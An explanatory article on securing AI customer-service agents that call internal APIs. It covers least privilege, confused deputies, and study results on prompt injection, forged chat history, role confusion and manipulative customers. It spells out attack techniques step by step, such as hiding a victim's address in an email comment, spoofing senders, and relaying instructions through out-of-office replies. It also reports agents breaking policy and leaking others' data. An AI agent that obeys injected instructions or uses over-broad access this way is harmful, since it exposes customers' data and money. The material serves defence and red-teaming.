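# Security of AI customer-service agents that query internal APIs: the risks of over-privileged tool access

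## How a customer-service agent reaches company systems

A customer-service agent is a language model that talks to a company's customers and can call the company's systems. On its own, the model only takes in text and generates more text. It can explain a returns policy, but it cannot look up an order, issue a refund or restore an account until the company connects it to the systems that do those things. Anyone can open the chat, including people who want a refund they aren't owed or somebody else's address. How much such people can get depends partly on how easily they can mislead the model and partly on what the company has connected to it.

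A customer-service agent reaches company systems through tools, which are functions that the model can ask the surrounding software to run, such as looking up an order. Each request, or tool call, contains the tool's name and the values the model fills in. Most tools connect to an internal API. An API (application programming interface) is a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. An internal API serves a company's own staff or software, and its builders did not expect customers to use it directly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for one connection standard, the Model Context Protocol. A growing share of these tools take actions rather than only fetch information.

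### An online shop with four tools

Take an online shop whose agent has these tools:

| Tool | Values the model fills in | What happens | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a customer | A name or email address | The software fetches the customer's record | Read |
| Read an order | An order number | The software fetches the goods, address and delivery status | Read |
| Issue a refund | An order number and an amount | The shop pays money back | Write |
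| Send an email | An address and a text | A message goes out under the shop's name | Write |

Read access lets an agent retrieve information without changing anything. Write access lets it change something, such as a record, a bank balance or, in a looser sense, the contents of someone's inbox. The shop in this example is invented but ordinary. In *Creating a customer service agent with client-side tools*, a tutorial for the AI company Anthropic, Albert (2024) builds an agent that looks up customers, retrieves their orders and cancels them.

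Suppose a customer asks, "Where is my parcel? The order number is 48213."

1. The shop's software adds the message to the model's context, which is all the text the model has to work from. The context already holds the shop's instructions and a description of each tool.
2. The model generates a tool call. It contains the name of the read-order tool and the value 48213.
3. The software takes out the name and the number and sends a request to the order API. To this request it attaches a credential, a secret key that the API accepts as proof of who is calling. The shop's developers stored the key in the software beforehand.
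4. The API returns the order record, which shows that the parcel reached the courier's depot this morning.
5. The software adds the record to the context and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model now either generates another tool call, in which case the loop repeats from the third step, or writes its answer to the customer.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a contract between the application and the model, under which the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives each tool's description and the result of each call, but never the code that runs the tool. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same process for OpenAI's models. The model suggests fetching data or taking an action, and the developer's code does so, then returns the output to the model along with the earlier conversation.

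So the model chooses the tool and the values, while the software holds the credential. This split keeps the key out of the chat, which is worth having, since a model cannot repeat a key it never received. It protects less than one might think, though. A stranger who can steer the model's choices has no need of the key, because the software will attach it to whatever call the model generates. Suppose the customer types 48214, which is someone else's order. The model fills in 48214, the software sends it with a valid credential, and unless the software or the API checks whose order it is, the record comes back into the chat. (When an API lacks that check, security engineers call the flaw broken object-level authorization.)

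The split also lets the shop intervene before the software acts on a tool call. Ordinary code can check each proposed call against a fixed rule and always block those that break it, however persuasive the conversation was.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting that party access to certain information. In a modern system, authorization usually means deciding whether the party may perform one particular operation, such as reading a specific order or refunding a specific amount.

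A request can pass authentication when it should fail authorization. The shop's order API correctly authenticates the software by its key, but the key doesn't identify the person in the chat. Surapani and colleagues trace the difficulty to the number of parties involved. The party that chooses an action, the user who asked for something, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. In an older web shop, the customer logged in and clicked on an order, and the site could check the click against the login. With an agent in the middle, the customer's identity has to be passed along to wherever the check happens, and this step is easy to forget. Surapani and colleagues want authorization for reads as well as writes, even though the consequences differ.

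The credential in the third step usually belongs to a service account, which is a login for software rather than a person. Salesforce (2025), in its guide to building customer-facing agents on Agentforce, explains that an agent for employees runs with the permissions of the logged-in employee. A service agent for customers instead runs as an "agent user" with its own profile and role, and that user's permissions determine what the agent can do. The two differ because an employee already has an account in the company's internal systems, with deliberately chosen limits, whereas a customer normally has no such account for the agent to use.

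In the simplest design, a service account that serves every customer needs access to every customer's orders. Because the shared login doesn't distinguish between customers, the company has to add that distinction back. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* divides an agent's actions into public ones, such as answering a question about company policy, which need no login, and private ones, such as changing account details, which should run only after the customer has authenticated. Salesforce supplies some ready-made parts for this, but the company deploying the agent has to configure them.

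ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, which covers a rival business platform, warns that its access lists control who can invoke an agent but do not restrict what the agent can do once it is running. That depends on the identity the agent runs under, which is the invoking user's by default but can instead be that of a dedicated "AI user". In a public chat, the company wants everyone to be able to start a conversation, so almost all of the protection has to come from limits on what the agent can do.

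### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial also lists eight design principles for protecting information. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine after someone misuses a privilege. An agent is over-privileged if it has more access than its task needs.

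The tutorial opens with an example similar to the shop's situation. An airline lets a reservation agent make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but may withhold the authority to print the full list of bookings. Both powers concern the same records, but they differ in how many records one person can access at once. The shop faces the same choice when it decides whether "find a customer" should return one exact match or every customer named Smith.

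An agent's reach, which security writers often call its blast radius, is all the records and actions that its credentials and tools make available. Least privilege means keeping that reach close to what the job requires. This depends on knowing what the job requires, which is an open problem for AI agents in general. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions it will need to take. The draft concentrates on agents inside companies and leaves public-facing ones for possible later work. Least privilege is easier to establish for the shop's agent, because it does only a handful of things and the staff who did them before can list them.

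### The confused deputy

The principle of least privilege limits a program to the authority it needs, but a program can still do harm if someone else can direct how it uses that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to collect statistics, so it let the compiler write files in its home directory, which held both the statistics file and the company's billing file. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing file.

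The problem, according to Hardy, was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the company's licence, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. This made it a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds them inadequate. The compiler could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. He also points out that the code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the company added the licence.

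In the shop, the order number corresponds to the file name and the service account to the licence. The customer supplies 48214, and the API checks whether the service account may read that order, which it may. Hardy's remark about timing also applies. A read-order tool can be harmless while its service account can read only delivery dates, then start to disclose addresses when a colleague widens the account's access for another project, even if nobody changes the tool.

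His own remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder had defined as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object it names. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the compiler would keep its own ticket for the statistics. Because a ticket both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it, a user with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it to give the compiler.

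### Excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes ranked lists of software risks, including one for applications built on language models. An entry on that list, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model produces unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever the cause. Such output may result from an attack or from a model error, such as making up an order number and issuing a refund for it. OWASP traces the vulnerability to three root causes, which often occur together.

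Excessive functionality means the agent has functions it does not need for its work. The shop's developers might install a ready-made order module for its lookup function and also get functions for editing and deleting orders. Or they might try a discount-code tool during development, decide not to use it, and leave it connected.

A tool with a narrow function can still have excessive permissions if its login allows more than the tool needs. The read-order tool only needs to read, but the shop has connected it to the database through an account that can also change and delete records. OWASP's other example is the shared service account mentioned earlier, where a tool that should act for one user runs under a privileged identity that can open everybody's files. Removing some of the agent's tools doesn't reduce the permissions of those that remain. If all four of the shop's tools run on an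 administrator's login, one programming mistake in the order lookup could expose the whole database.

Excessive autonomy means that high-impact actions go through without an independent check. The shop's refund tool has this problem if it pays any amount the model enters, with no upper limit and no staff approval for large refunds. An agent that handles refunds needs both the refund function and the permission to make payments.

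Excessive agency moved from sixth place to third in the new edition of OWASP's risk ranking, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The edition, which OWASP (2026) announced in September, is the first to weigh experts' votes against a large body of real incidents. Michael Bargury said in the announcement that expert judgment matches the incident record more clearly on this risk than on any other, but his company, Zenity, sells security for AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. A ranking of risks also cannot establish what makes one incident worse than another.

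### Access and gullibility

Prompt injection, which still heads the list, is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions. It is direct when the outsider types it into the chat, and indirect when they place it in content the model reads, such as a delivery note. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that nobody may ever fully fix the problem, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far and makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Tymshare could in principle repair its compiler, but a language model is what he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". Designers should assume that a successful injection can do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools.

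This is the strong form of an assumption behind much of the security advice on agents, that the damage depends more on access than on how easily the model is fooled. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar position by comparing an AI agent to a human in customer support. Companies expect customers to lie to support staff and sometimes succeed, so they use fixed systems to cap each customer's refunds.

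The best reason to doubt the claim comes from the same article, which says that most attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI knows about fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. If training can stop most attacks, a model's gullibility matters a good deal, and a company might reasonably spend its effort on a better model. Yet the article also reproduces an email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 and that worked half the time in testing.

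The expected loss is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the loss from each success. Better training lowers the chance of success, and narrower access lowers the loss. A public chat lets strangers try repeatedly. If one attempt in a hundred works, and attempts are independent, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a company that watches its logs may notice the first fifty. Still, a low success rate protects much less when attackers can keep trying, while a cap on refunds applies equally to every attempt.

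The harder objection is that access can be cut only so far. The shop's agent must be able to read orders and pay refunds to be useful, and even with only those powers, it depends on the model's judgment to tell an honest complaint from a false one. If most of the harm in practice comes from powers that agents need for their work, the claim that limiting access matters more than making the model harder to fool is much weaker than its supporters suppose. The claim would also be in doubt if agents with broad access withstood years of determined attacks because their models were hard to fool. It is supported wherever strangers fooled two agents about equally badly and the losses depended on what each agent could reach.

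## How outsiders steer the agent

An outsider influences a tool call by getting text into the model's context. A customer can type it into the chat, add it by altering the conversation record, or leave it somewhere the agent will later read. In the simplest case, the text is an ordinary-looking request for something the agent should refuse.

### Routes into the context

A customer who wants a refund on a parcel that arrived in good order can ask the shop's agent for one, and the result depends on how firmly the model applies the refund rules in its instructions. The customer can also lie, claiming that the box was empty or that someone at the shop approved the refund yesterday.

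In direct injection, the customer poses as somebody with authority over the agent, such as a developer running a test, and gives it new instructions. Model providers try to prevent this by labelling each message in the context with a role. The system role marks the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user role the customer's messages, the assistant role the model's earlier replies, and the tool role the results of tool calls. Providers then train the model to give system messages the most weight and tool results the least, a ranking known as the instruction hierarchy.

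Customers can get around the labels by forging the conversation history. Some websites store this history in the customer's browser and send the model whatever the browser returns. A customer who can edit web requests can then forge a message in which the agent agrees to a refund, or add one under the system label, and the model cannot distinguish it from a real message.

In indirect injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent later fetches, such as support tickets, emails, product reviews, help pages that users can edit, or even the name and delivery-note fields in a customer's own profile. This appeals to attackers because it can reach other people's conversations. Text typed into the chat affects only the attacker's own session, but a planted review can affect anyone who asks about the product, and a planted ticket may reach an agent that works for staff and has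 wider access. The text also stays in place until somebody finds and removes it.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

The role labels are only markers in a single stream of text, and a model has to learn from training what they mean. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, investigated whether models use them to tell where text came from. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for each role, then trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, to identify the markers from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

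The team ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own written reasoning. On average, the probe gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when there were no markers, and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as the user's. Writing style was enough to produce the internal state that the markers are supposed to produce, even when the markers conflicted with the style.

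Outsiders can choose the style of what they write, even though providers control the markers. In an experiment by Ye and colleagues, agents had to summarize a web page containing a fake user command to send a secret file to an outside server. The attack succeeded 0–2% of the time on every model but one, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding a passage in the style of the model's own reasoning raised the rates to 56–70%. In a related chat test, rewording such passages to change the style but keep the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injection mostly by recognizing attacks similar to those in their training, which leaves them exposed to unfamiliar ones.

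The labels still have some value. In a study of real chatbot software, the same instructions had very different effects depending on their label.

### The study of chatbot plugins

*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 third-party plugins that add a chatbot to a website, seven for WordPress and ten that work on any site. Small businesses are the typical users, and the study left out enterprise platforms such as Zendesk. The researchers searched an August 2024 archive of the public web and found traces of the plugins on 10,417 sites. By April 2025 the number had reached 17,474. These counts overstate the number of working chatbots. The team checked 200 of the sites by hand, and 125 had a chatbot that answered.

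Eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 sites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking it. Seven of them allowed visitors to forge both system and assistant messages. The researchers tried forged messages on 300 live chatbots, aiming only to obtain their system prompts. Asking for the prompt worked on 1% of the chatbots, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%. Altogether, the researchers obtained prompts from 219 chatbots, or 73%.

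Fifteen plugins could also collect text from the host site to help answer questions, without distinguishing the owner's product descriptions from visitors' comments. Among 100 randomly chosen shops that used the most popular plugin, 36 displayed customer reviews or comments on their product pages, and 13 had a chatbot that repeated details from them. Those 13 shops were exposed to indirect injection, whether or not anyone had tried it.

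Most of these chatbots could only converse, but a growing number could use tools. The most popular plugin introduced tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers found 144 chatbots using them. Forty-two had tools that their sites' developers had built for tasks such as tracking orders.

To measure what an attacker could do, the team built a local copy of a typical plugin, set it up as a sales agent for a water bottle maker, and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used three system prompts modelled on those on live sites. The weak prompt assigned the sales role without strict limits, the hardened prompt also forbade unrelated tasks, and the third added an explicit ban on writing code.

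In the task-hijacking test, the attacker tried to make the sales agent write a short computer program at the site owner's expense. The tool-hijacking test used a tool that notifies a staff channel when a customer mentions certain topics. Here the attacker tried to make the agent post a malicious link in a channel that the whole company reads. Each combination ran ten times, with these average success rates:

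| Attack | Label on the attacker's text | Weak prompt | Hardened prompt | Hardened prompt with coding ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task hijacking | User | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Task hijacking | Assistant (forged) | 59% | 38% | 15% |
| Task hijacking | System (forged) | 98% | 62% | 24% |
| Tool hijacking | User | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| Tool hijacking | Assistant (forged) | 48% | 67% | 71% |
| Tool hijacking | System (forged) | 30% | 40% | 60% |

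The system rows cover only OpenAI's five models because the others do not accept extra system messages mid-conversation. The remaining rows cover all 11 models.

Hardening the prompt worked well against task hijacking but did nothing to stop tool hijacking, and with forged messages the attack success rate rose. A likely reason is that the hardened prompts forbade coding and unrelated work, and sending a notification is neither. When Kaya and colleagues hardened the tool's own instructions, for example by telling the model to use only the preset channel and topics, attack success rates fell by 40–75%. Prompt hardening can therefore help protect tools, but it has to address the particular tool, and some attacks still succeed.

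The 37% average for ordinary customer messages combines very different results across models. With the weak prompt, all three Gemini models and Anthropic's small Claude 3.5 Haiku failed every time, while the other seven models failed once in 70 runs. Against this simple attack, the choice of model mattered far more than the wording of the prompt. But the advantage of a resistant model depended on the plugin handling message labels properly. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all ten attempts sent as user messages but none of the ten sent as forged assistant messages.

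The team tested indirect injection with a planted review designed to make the agent search for a rival's bottles and show the results to an innocent customer. The attack succeeded in 6–13% of runs when the software labelled the retrieved text as a tool result, depending on the system prompt and the formatting. It succeeded in 28–41% of runs when the software added the text to the system prompt, as some of the plugins do.

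The attacks were simple, with only the best of five versions kept for each goal, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to how current models would fare against skilled attackers. The comparisons between labels are more useful because they show how badly careless software can weaken the effect of a model's training.

Forged history is also the only route with a standard fix that fully closes it. The company can keep the conversation on its own server, or attach a cryptographic signature to each genuine message so the software can reject forgeries. After the researchers reported the flaw in October 2024, the developer of the most popular plugin moved message handling to the server by December. The developer of another plugin replied that some workflows rely on modifying messages, and added only a warning in the logs. Neither developer had addressed the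 indirect route.

### Customers who lie

A dishonest customer may steer the agent without sending anything that resembles an injection. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, built an automated attacker that reads a company's policy, identifies the rules in its way, and plans a conversation around them. For instance, to cancel a non-cancellable airline ticket, it might claim to have bought insurance and avoid mentioning the fare type.

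In 20 airline scenarios, this attacker got an agent running on GPT-4o to break policy in 70% of single tries. A simulated customer who asked for the forbidden action without a plan succeeded in 42.5%, and a well-known jailbreak, a standard text meant to switch off a model's restrictions, succeeded in 35%.

Results were much better in 30 retail scenarios, where the agent had to authenticate the customer before any sensitive action and had a tool for doing so. GPT-4o broke this rule in 2.5% of tries, although the weakest model, Qwen2.5, broke it in 31.7%. The kind of rule probably explains much of the improvement, because a customer can misdescribe the circumstances that cancellation rules depend on but has little room to argue with "authenticate first".

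GPT-4o is now an old model, and real customers rarely have the company's full internal policy. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against a simulated customer who sees neither the policy nor the tools and has to discover the limits by talking to the agent. In each attack, the customer uses a cover story and a series of persuasion tactics, such as urgency or a claim that another agent already approved the request, and adapts them to the agent's replies. The retail agent has 33 tools and a policy that explicitly forbids what the customer wants.

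Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 28% of these cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 34%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 36%, and three other models in 42–48%. When the simulated customer had no prescribed tactics, Opus 4.8 failed in 12% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 22%. These failures include cases where the agent refuses the forbidden request but then doesn't complete the permitted alternative that the customer accepts, so they are not rates of successful fraud.

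The agents were easier to manipulate when the simulated customer first completed an unrelated, legitimate task in the same conversation. The average failure rate rose from 39% to 56%. Conversation length alone does not explain the increase. For two models, Hashemi Rad and colleagues compared conversations of similar length and found failures in 57% of those with a legitimate task first, against 40% of those without one. Repeating the full policy just before the attack made no difference to the two models they tested that way.

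In *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), four models acting as banking agents safely handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of 107 fraud attempts. These results are preliminary. Each case ran once, a language model did all the grading, and the test included no honest customers, so it cannot show whether a safer agent was merely refusing more requests. Both researchers work for LeanMCP, which makes software for AI agents.

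Pai and Xian's cases still show a difficulty that single-message tests miss, which is that earlier messages can make a routine request suspicious. A transfer between a customer's own accounts is routine unless the customer has already said that the money belongs to someone else. Every model failed at least seven of the nine cases about laundering or moving other people's money. The main test also gave the agents the relevant policy documents. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the right ones among 698, as a deployed agent would, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%.

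### Many attempts at a low rate

None of those failure rates is low. Suppose, though, that a company improves its agent until an attempt succeeds with only a small probability *p*. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which gives these values:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
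| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs roughly 0.69/*p* attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success, which is 69 attempts at a 1% rate and 693 at 0.1%. A model that is ten times harder to fool therefore requires ten times as many attempts. In a public chat, a script can easily make that many unless the company limits the number of attempts.

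Measured attacks don't behave like independent attempts, each with the same chance of success whatever happened before. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's published account of its test results. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the cumulative success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. Presumably the attacks succeeded early in some test situations and failed in others however often the attacker tried.

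The airline tests have the same pattern. GPT-4o's failure rate was 70% on a single try and rose to 85% within four tries. It would have risen to 99% if each try were independent. In the retail tests, all of its failures came from two of the 30 scenarios.

The formula overstates the danger when the agent reliably refuses most malicious requests and is weak against only a few. But an attacker needs only one request that works and can keep using it. Attackers also learn from refusals, which raises their chances on later tries. A list of the requests that get through is therefore more informative than an average success rate, particularly if one of them is the refund.

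### How far better models and filters can go

There is a serious case for relying on better models. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a constrained coding environment with no added safeguards. In Anthropic's later tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 resisted indirect injection better than earlier models. Its relative weakness is that it tends to accept claims of authorization it cannot verify, such as those a dishonest customer might make.

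A perfect score of zero successful attacks in 200 attempts is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%, assuming the attempts were a single series of independent tries. Scores also depend on who is attacking. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which human attackers who could adapt their approach reached success rates of up to 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark results.

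Companies can add filters, separate programs that block suspicious messages or tool calls. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tried two on their retail agents. Tool-Guard is ordinary code that checks each proposed change against the policy and the database. Policy-Guard uses a second language model to review the proposed change and the whole conversation. Tool-Guard reduced the average failure rate by 8 percentage points and Policy-Guard by 9, leaving it at about 30% in both cases.

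Tool-Guard misses some of the remaining violations because its code cannot detect those that are evident only from the conversation. Policy-Guard can detect them, but it interfered more with legitimate requests. On a measure that combines safe refusal with success on matching legitimate requests, Tool-Guard improved all six agents, by 9 points on average. Policy-Guard's average gain was 2 points, and it made two agents slightly worse.

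Similarly, reminders in the prompt become less effective as the attacker keeps trying. Nakash and colleagues found that repeating the relevant parts of the policy before every reply lowered the attacker's success on a single try, but by the fourth try the attacker again succeeded in more than 80% of airline scenarios, averaged over five models.

On present evidence, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is right that some risk will remain after every such improvement. His stronger suggestion, that nobody may ever fully fix prompt injection, is harder to assess because today's failure rates cannot rule out a future model that reliably separates instructions from data. Such a model would remove much of the danger from planted reviews and forged authority. However, when a customer says the box was empty, the message alone would still not be enough to verify the claim.

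## Why internal APIs fail behind a public chat

When a customer has talked the model into an improper tool call, the internal API is the next thing that could block the call, but it often doesn't. The shop's order API may have run for years without a complaint, and the developers who connected the agent had no need to change it, but connecting the agent changed who could get a request to it.

### What the builders relied on

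Before the shop had an AI agent, customers phoned the support desk. An employee asked for a name and postcode, typed the order number into a support screen and read out the delivery status. The screen fetched the order from the same API that the agent now uses. Its builders could reasonably rely on four conditions.

*Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an older approach in which companies enforce controls only at the edge of their network, usually at a gateway for outside traffic. Internal callers often reach an API without passing through a gateway. Under this approach "access is authorization", meaning that any program able to send the API a request may use anything the API offers. The agent's software runs on the shop's own servers, so its requests come from inside the network even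 when a stranger's message prompted them.

Before the agent, the requests came from trained employees. The log recorded a name beside every order they opened, so someone who looked up an ex-partner's address risked dismissal. With that deterrent, a shop can give support staff access to every customer's orders, which they need because any customer may phone. With the agent, the log shows the same service account beside every request, and the person in the chat may be anonymous. An employee might also open only a hundred orders a day, so the API's builders had little reason to limit how many it returns.

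The order API returns everything the shop stores about an order, including staff notes and a fraud score. The support screen displays only the five fields that employees need, but the agent gets its data straight from the API, so it receives the whole record.

Finally, internal APIs were designed to be called after the customer's identity had been checked. An employee did this on the phone and the login did it on the website, so a second check in the API seemed redundant. Once an AI agent takes over, the check falls to the surrounding software or, if nobody planned for it, to the model.

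NIST recommends treating internal and external callers the same way. On every request, each service should check both the calling program and the person it is acting for. Adding these checks to an API that already works takes effort and produces no visible result, and few companies will have noticed the need. According to OWASP, companies use APIs for internal tasks and with outside partners, and many of these APIs never undergo rigorous security testing.

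### Four flaws in the shop's API

OWASP's API Security Top 10 (2023) ranks broken object-level authorization as the top API risk. This flaw, which web developers also call insecure direct object reference, lets a customer read order 48214 just by asking for it, even if it belongs to someone else. OWASP advises developers to consider an authorization check in every function that uses an identifier from the user to fetch data. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, links the flaw to a 2019 breach that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files.

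The order API may fail even if it checks authorization. NIST separates missing authorization, where no check on individual records exists, from incorrect authorization, where the program checks the wrong identity, permission or record. Agents make incorrect authorization easy to create, because the API checks the service account's permissions instead of the customer's. Beede reports this fault in *Confused Deputies in Slack*, based on a month of test attacks on two agents that served a company's staff. The agents acted with over-privileged service accounts instead of the permissions of the person making the request. Replacing guessable order numbers with random ones helps only a little. CISA recommends the change but warns developers not to use random identifiers as a security measure in themselves.

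The third risk on OWASP's list is broken object property-level authorization, which concerns the fields inside a record. It combines two older entries, excessive data exposure, where the API returns too many fields, and mass assignment, where it accepts too many. *API 03:2023*, a summary of the entry, describes an API that returns whole records and relies on the client application to filter them, which an attacker can bypass by calling the API directly. The shop's customers can't call the API directly, but they don't need to, because the software copies the whole record into the model's context. The developers could instruct the model never to mention the fraud score, but then the model would be hiding fields as the old support screen did, and strangers could try to persuade it to reveal them.

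Mass assignment occurs when an API lets a caller set fields that the caller shouldn't control. Suppose the refund API accepts an optional field for a different bank account, which the finance team uses when a customer's card has expired. The support screen never sent that field. If the agent's software forwards whatever values the model generates, a customer can try to get the agent to fill it in.

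OWASP's fifth entry, broken function-level authorization, covers users who can run administrative functions meant for someone more senior. Its ninth, improper inventory management, covers APIs that a company has lost track of. According to NIST, this happens when teams build an API for debugging or a one-off business problem, skip the documentation and security review, and leave it running. Older versions also stay switched on because some program still depends on them.

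The shop's four tools do not touch such functions, but a general-purpose tool might. *The Chatbot That Called Our Admin API*, security-testing firm AppSec Labs' own account of a job for an unnamed client, describes a large customer-support chatbot with no fixed list of tools. The model wrote its own requests to the company's servers, and the servers carried them out. A tester asked in one message for their own account details and the full list of users. The model generated two requests, and the second, to an administrative export function, returned other users' data. The tester then supplied the address of an internal payments system, and the server tried to fetch data from there too.

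The short account doesn't explain how the model knew the name of the export function. Nobody outside the firm and its client can check the details, and the firm sells this kind of test. But the fault itself requires nothing unusual, just an export function that never checked its callers because only employees used to call it.

The remaining flaw arises when software puts a value from the model into a web address or a database query without checking it. If the value determines which server the software contacts, OWASP calls the result server-side request forgery, the seventh entry on its list. The payments request was an attempt at this. AppSec Labs' *When the AI Builds Your API Call* describes a document-management system whose model turned users' questions into internal searches. An attacker got the model to name an administrator as the documents' owner and to include sensitive files, and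 the system returned documents that the user had no right to see.

NIST asks for checks that an input has the right form and that it isn't malicious. An order number is easy to check because the software can reject anything other than five digits. Input to the shop's "find a customer" tool is harder to check because the tool takes a name or an email address, and email addresses can take stranger forms than most developers expect.

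### One address, two readings

At the hacker conference DEF CON 34, Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, presented attacks on customer-service agents. In a few weekends, without automated scanners, the attacks had earned over $50,000 in bounties, which businesses pay to outsiders who report flaws. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) explains how the attacks work. The most instructive ones exploit differences in how two programs interpret the same address or sender.

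Email standards allow comments inside addresses, and mail servers ignore these comments. In one attack, the attacker gives the agent their own address with the victim's address hidden in a comment.

1. The mail system drops the comment and recognizes the attacker's address. The attacker authenticates honestly, as themselves.
2. To look up the account, the agent's software pastes the address into an internal web request exactly as the attacker wrote it, comment included.
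3. The receiving server knows nothing about email comments. It applies the rules for web addresses, under which the comment's contents look like a second email value, and it uses that one.
4. The victim's profile comes back into the attacker's chat.

Each program follows its own rules, so testing either one alone would find no fault. CISA's 2023 advisory gave the remedy, which is to convert input to a standard form before any access check and to make sure every part of the application converts it the same way.

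Agents can also mistake who sent a message. Some of the agents continue a chat by email and can act on the customer's account. In the simplest attack, the agent identified the sender by the visible "From" line, which anyone can forge. The attacker also put their own address in the CC line, so the agent's reply, with the victim's data, went to both the victim and the attacker.

Companies can block forged senders with email authentication, which checks whether a message came from the domain it names. But an email can carry more than one sender address. The researchers describe a message with two sender addresses and a separate field that determines where the reply goes. The authentication check passed because it covered the first address, which belonged to the attacker. The agent then looked up the account for the last address, which belonged to the victim, and sent the answer to the attacker.

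Even when every system identifies the same sender, an attacker can sometimes make a request come from the victim's account. The attacker sends the victim an email that appears to come from the company's support address, with an instruction for the agent in the subject line. If the victim has an out-of-office reply on, their mail server answers the real support address and repeats the subject. The agent then receives an authentic message from the victim's account containing the attacker's request. Email authentication establishes which system sent a message, but the agent treats it as proof of what the account's owner wants.

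Another mismatch let an attacker get around a limit on guesses. Before changing a phone number, one agent emailed a code to the account's address, asked the user for it, and stopped anyone who guessed too often. The limit compared addresses as plain text, so adding a comment to the address made it look new and gave the attacker three more guesses. This works only while the code stays the same. With a fixed six-digit code, an attacker would need about 167,000 spellings of the address for an even chance of guessing it, which is easy for a script. Counting guesses by account instead of by spelling removes the problem.

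In one case, an agent accepted an offer number from the customer, and the server used it as part of a file path. The attacker uploaded a file in place of a profile picture, then gave the agent an "offer number" that led to that file. The agent read out the discount code in the file as though it came from a genuine offer. A more sceptical model would hardly have helped, because the false information came through the company's own tool.

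The remaining findings mostly concern other routes to the same accounts:

- An automated phone line can forget failed attempts as soon as the caller hangs up. The researchers took over one account by trying the last four digits of a US Social Security number, which have only 10,000 possible values.
- An agent that monitors the support inbox also sees password-reset codes for the company's accounts on other services. An attacker can send it an instruction about the next message from such a service, then request a genuine reset.
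- Where staff approve the agent's actions, one email can carry a harmless formatted version for the employee and a different plain version that the agent processes. An attacker can also type a fake earlier exchange into an email so that the support software displays it as a colleague's approval, in their example for a $4,200 refund.
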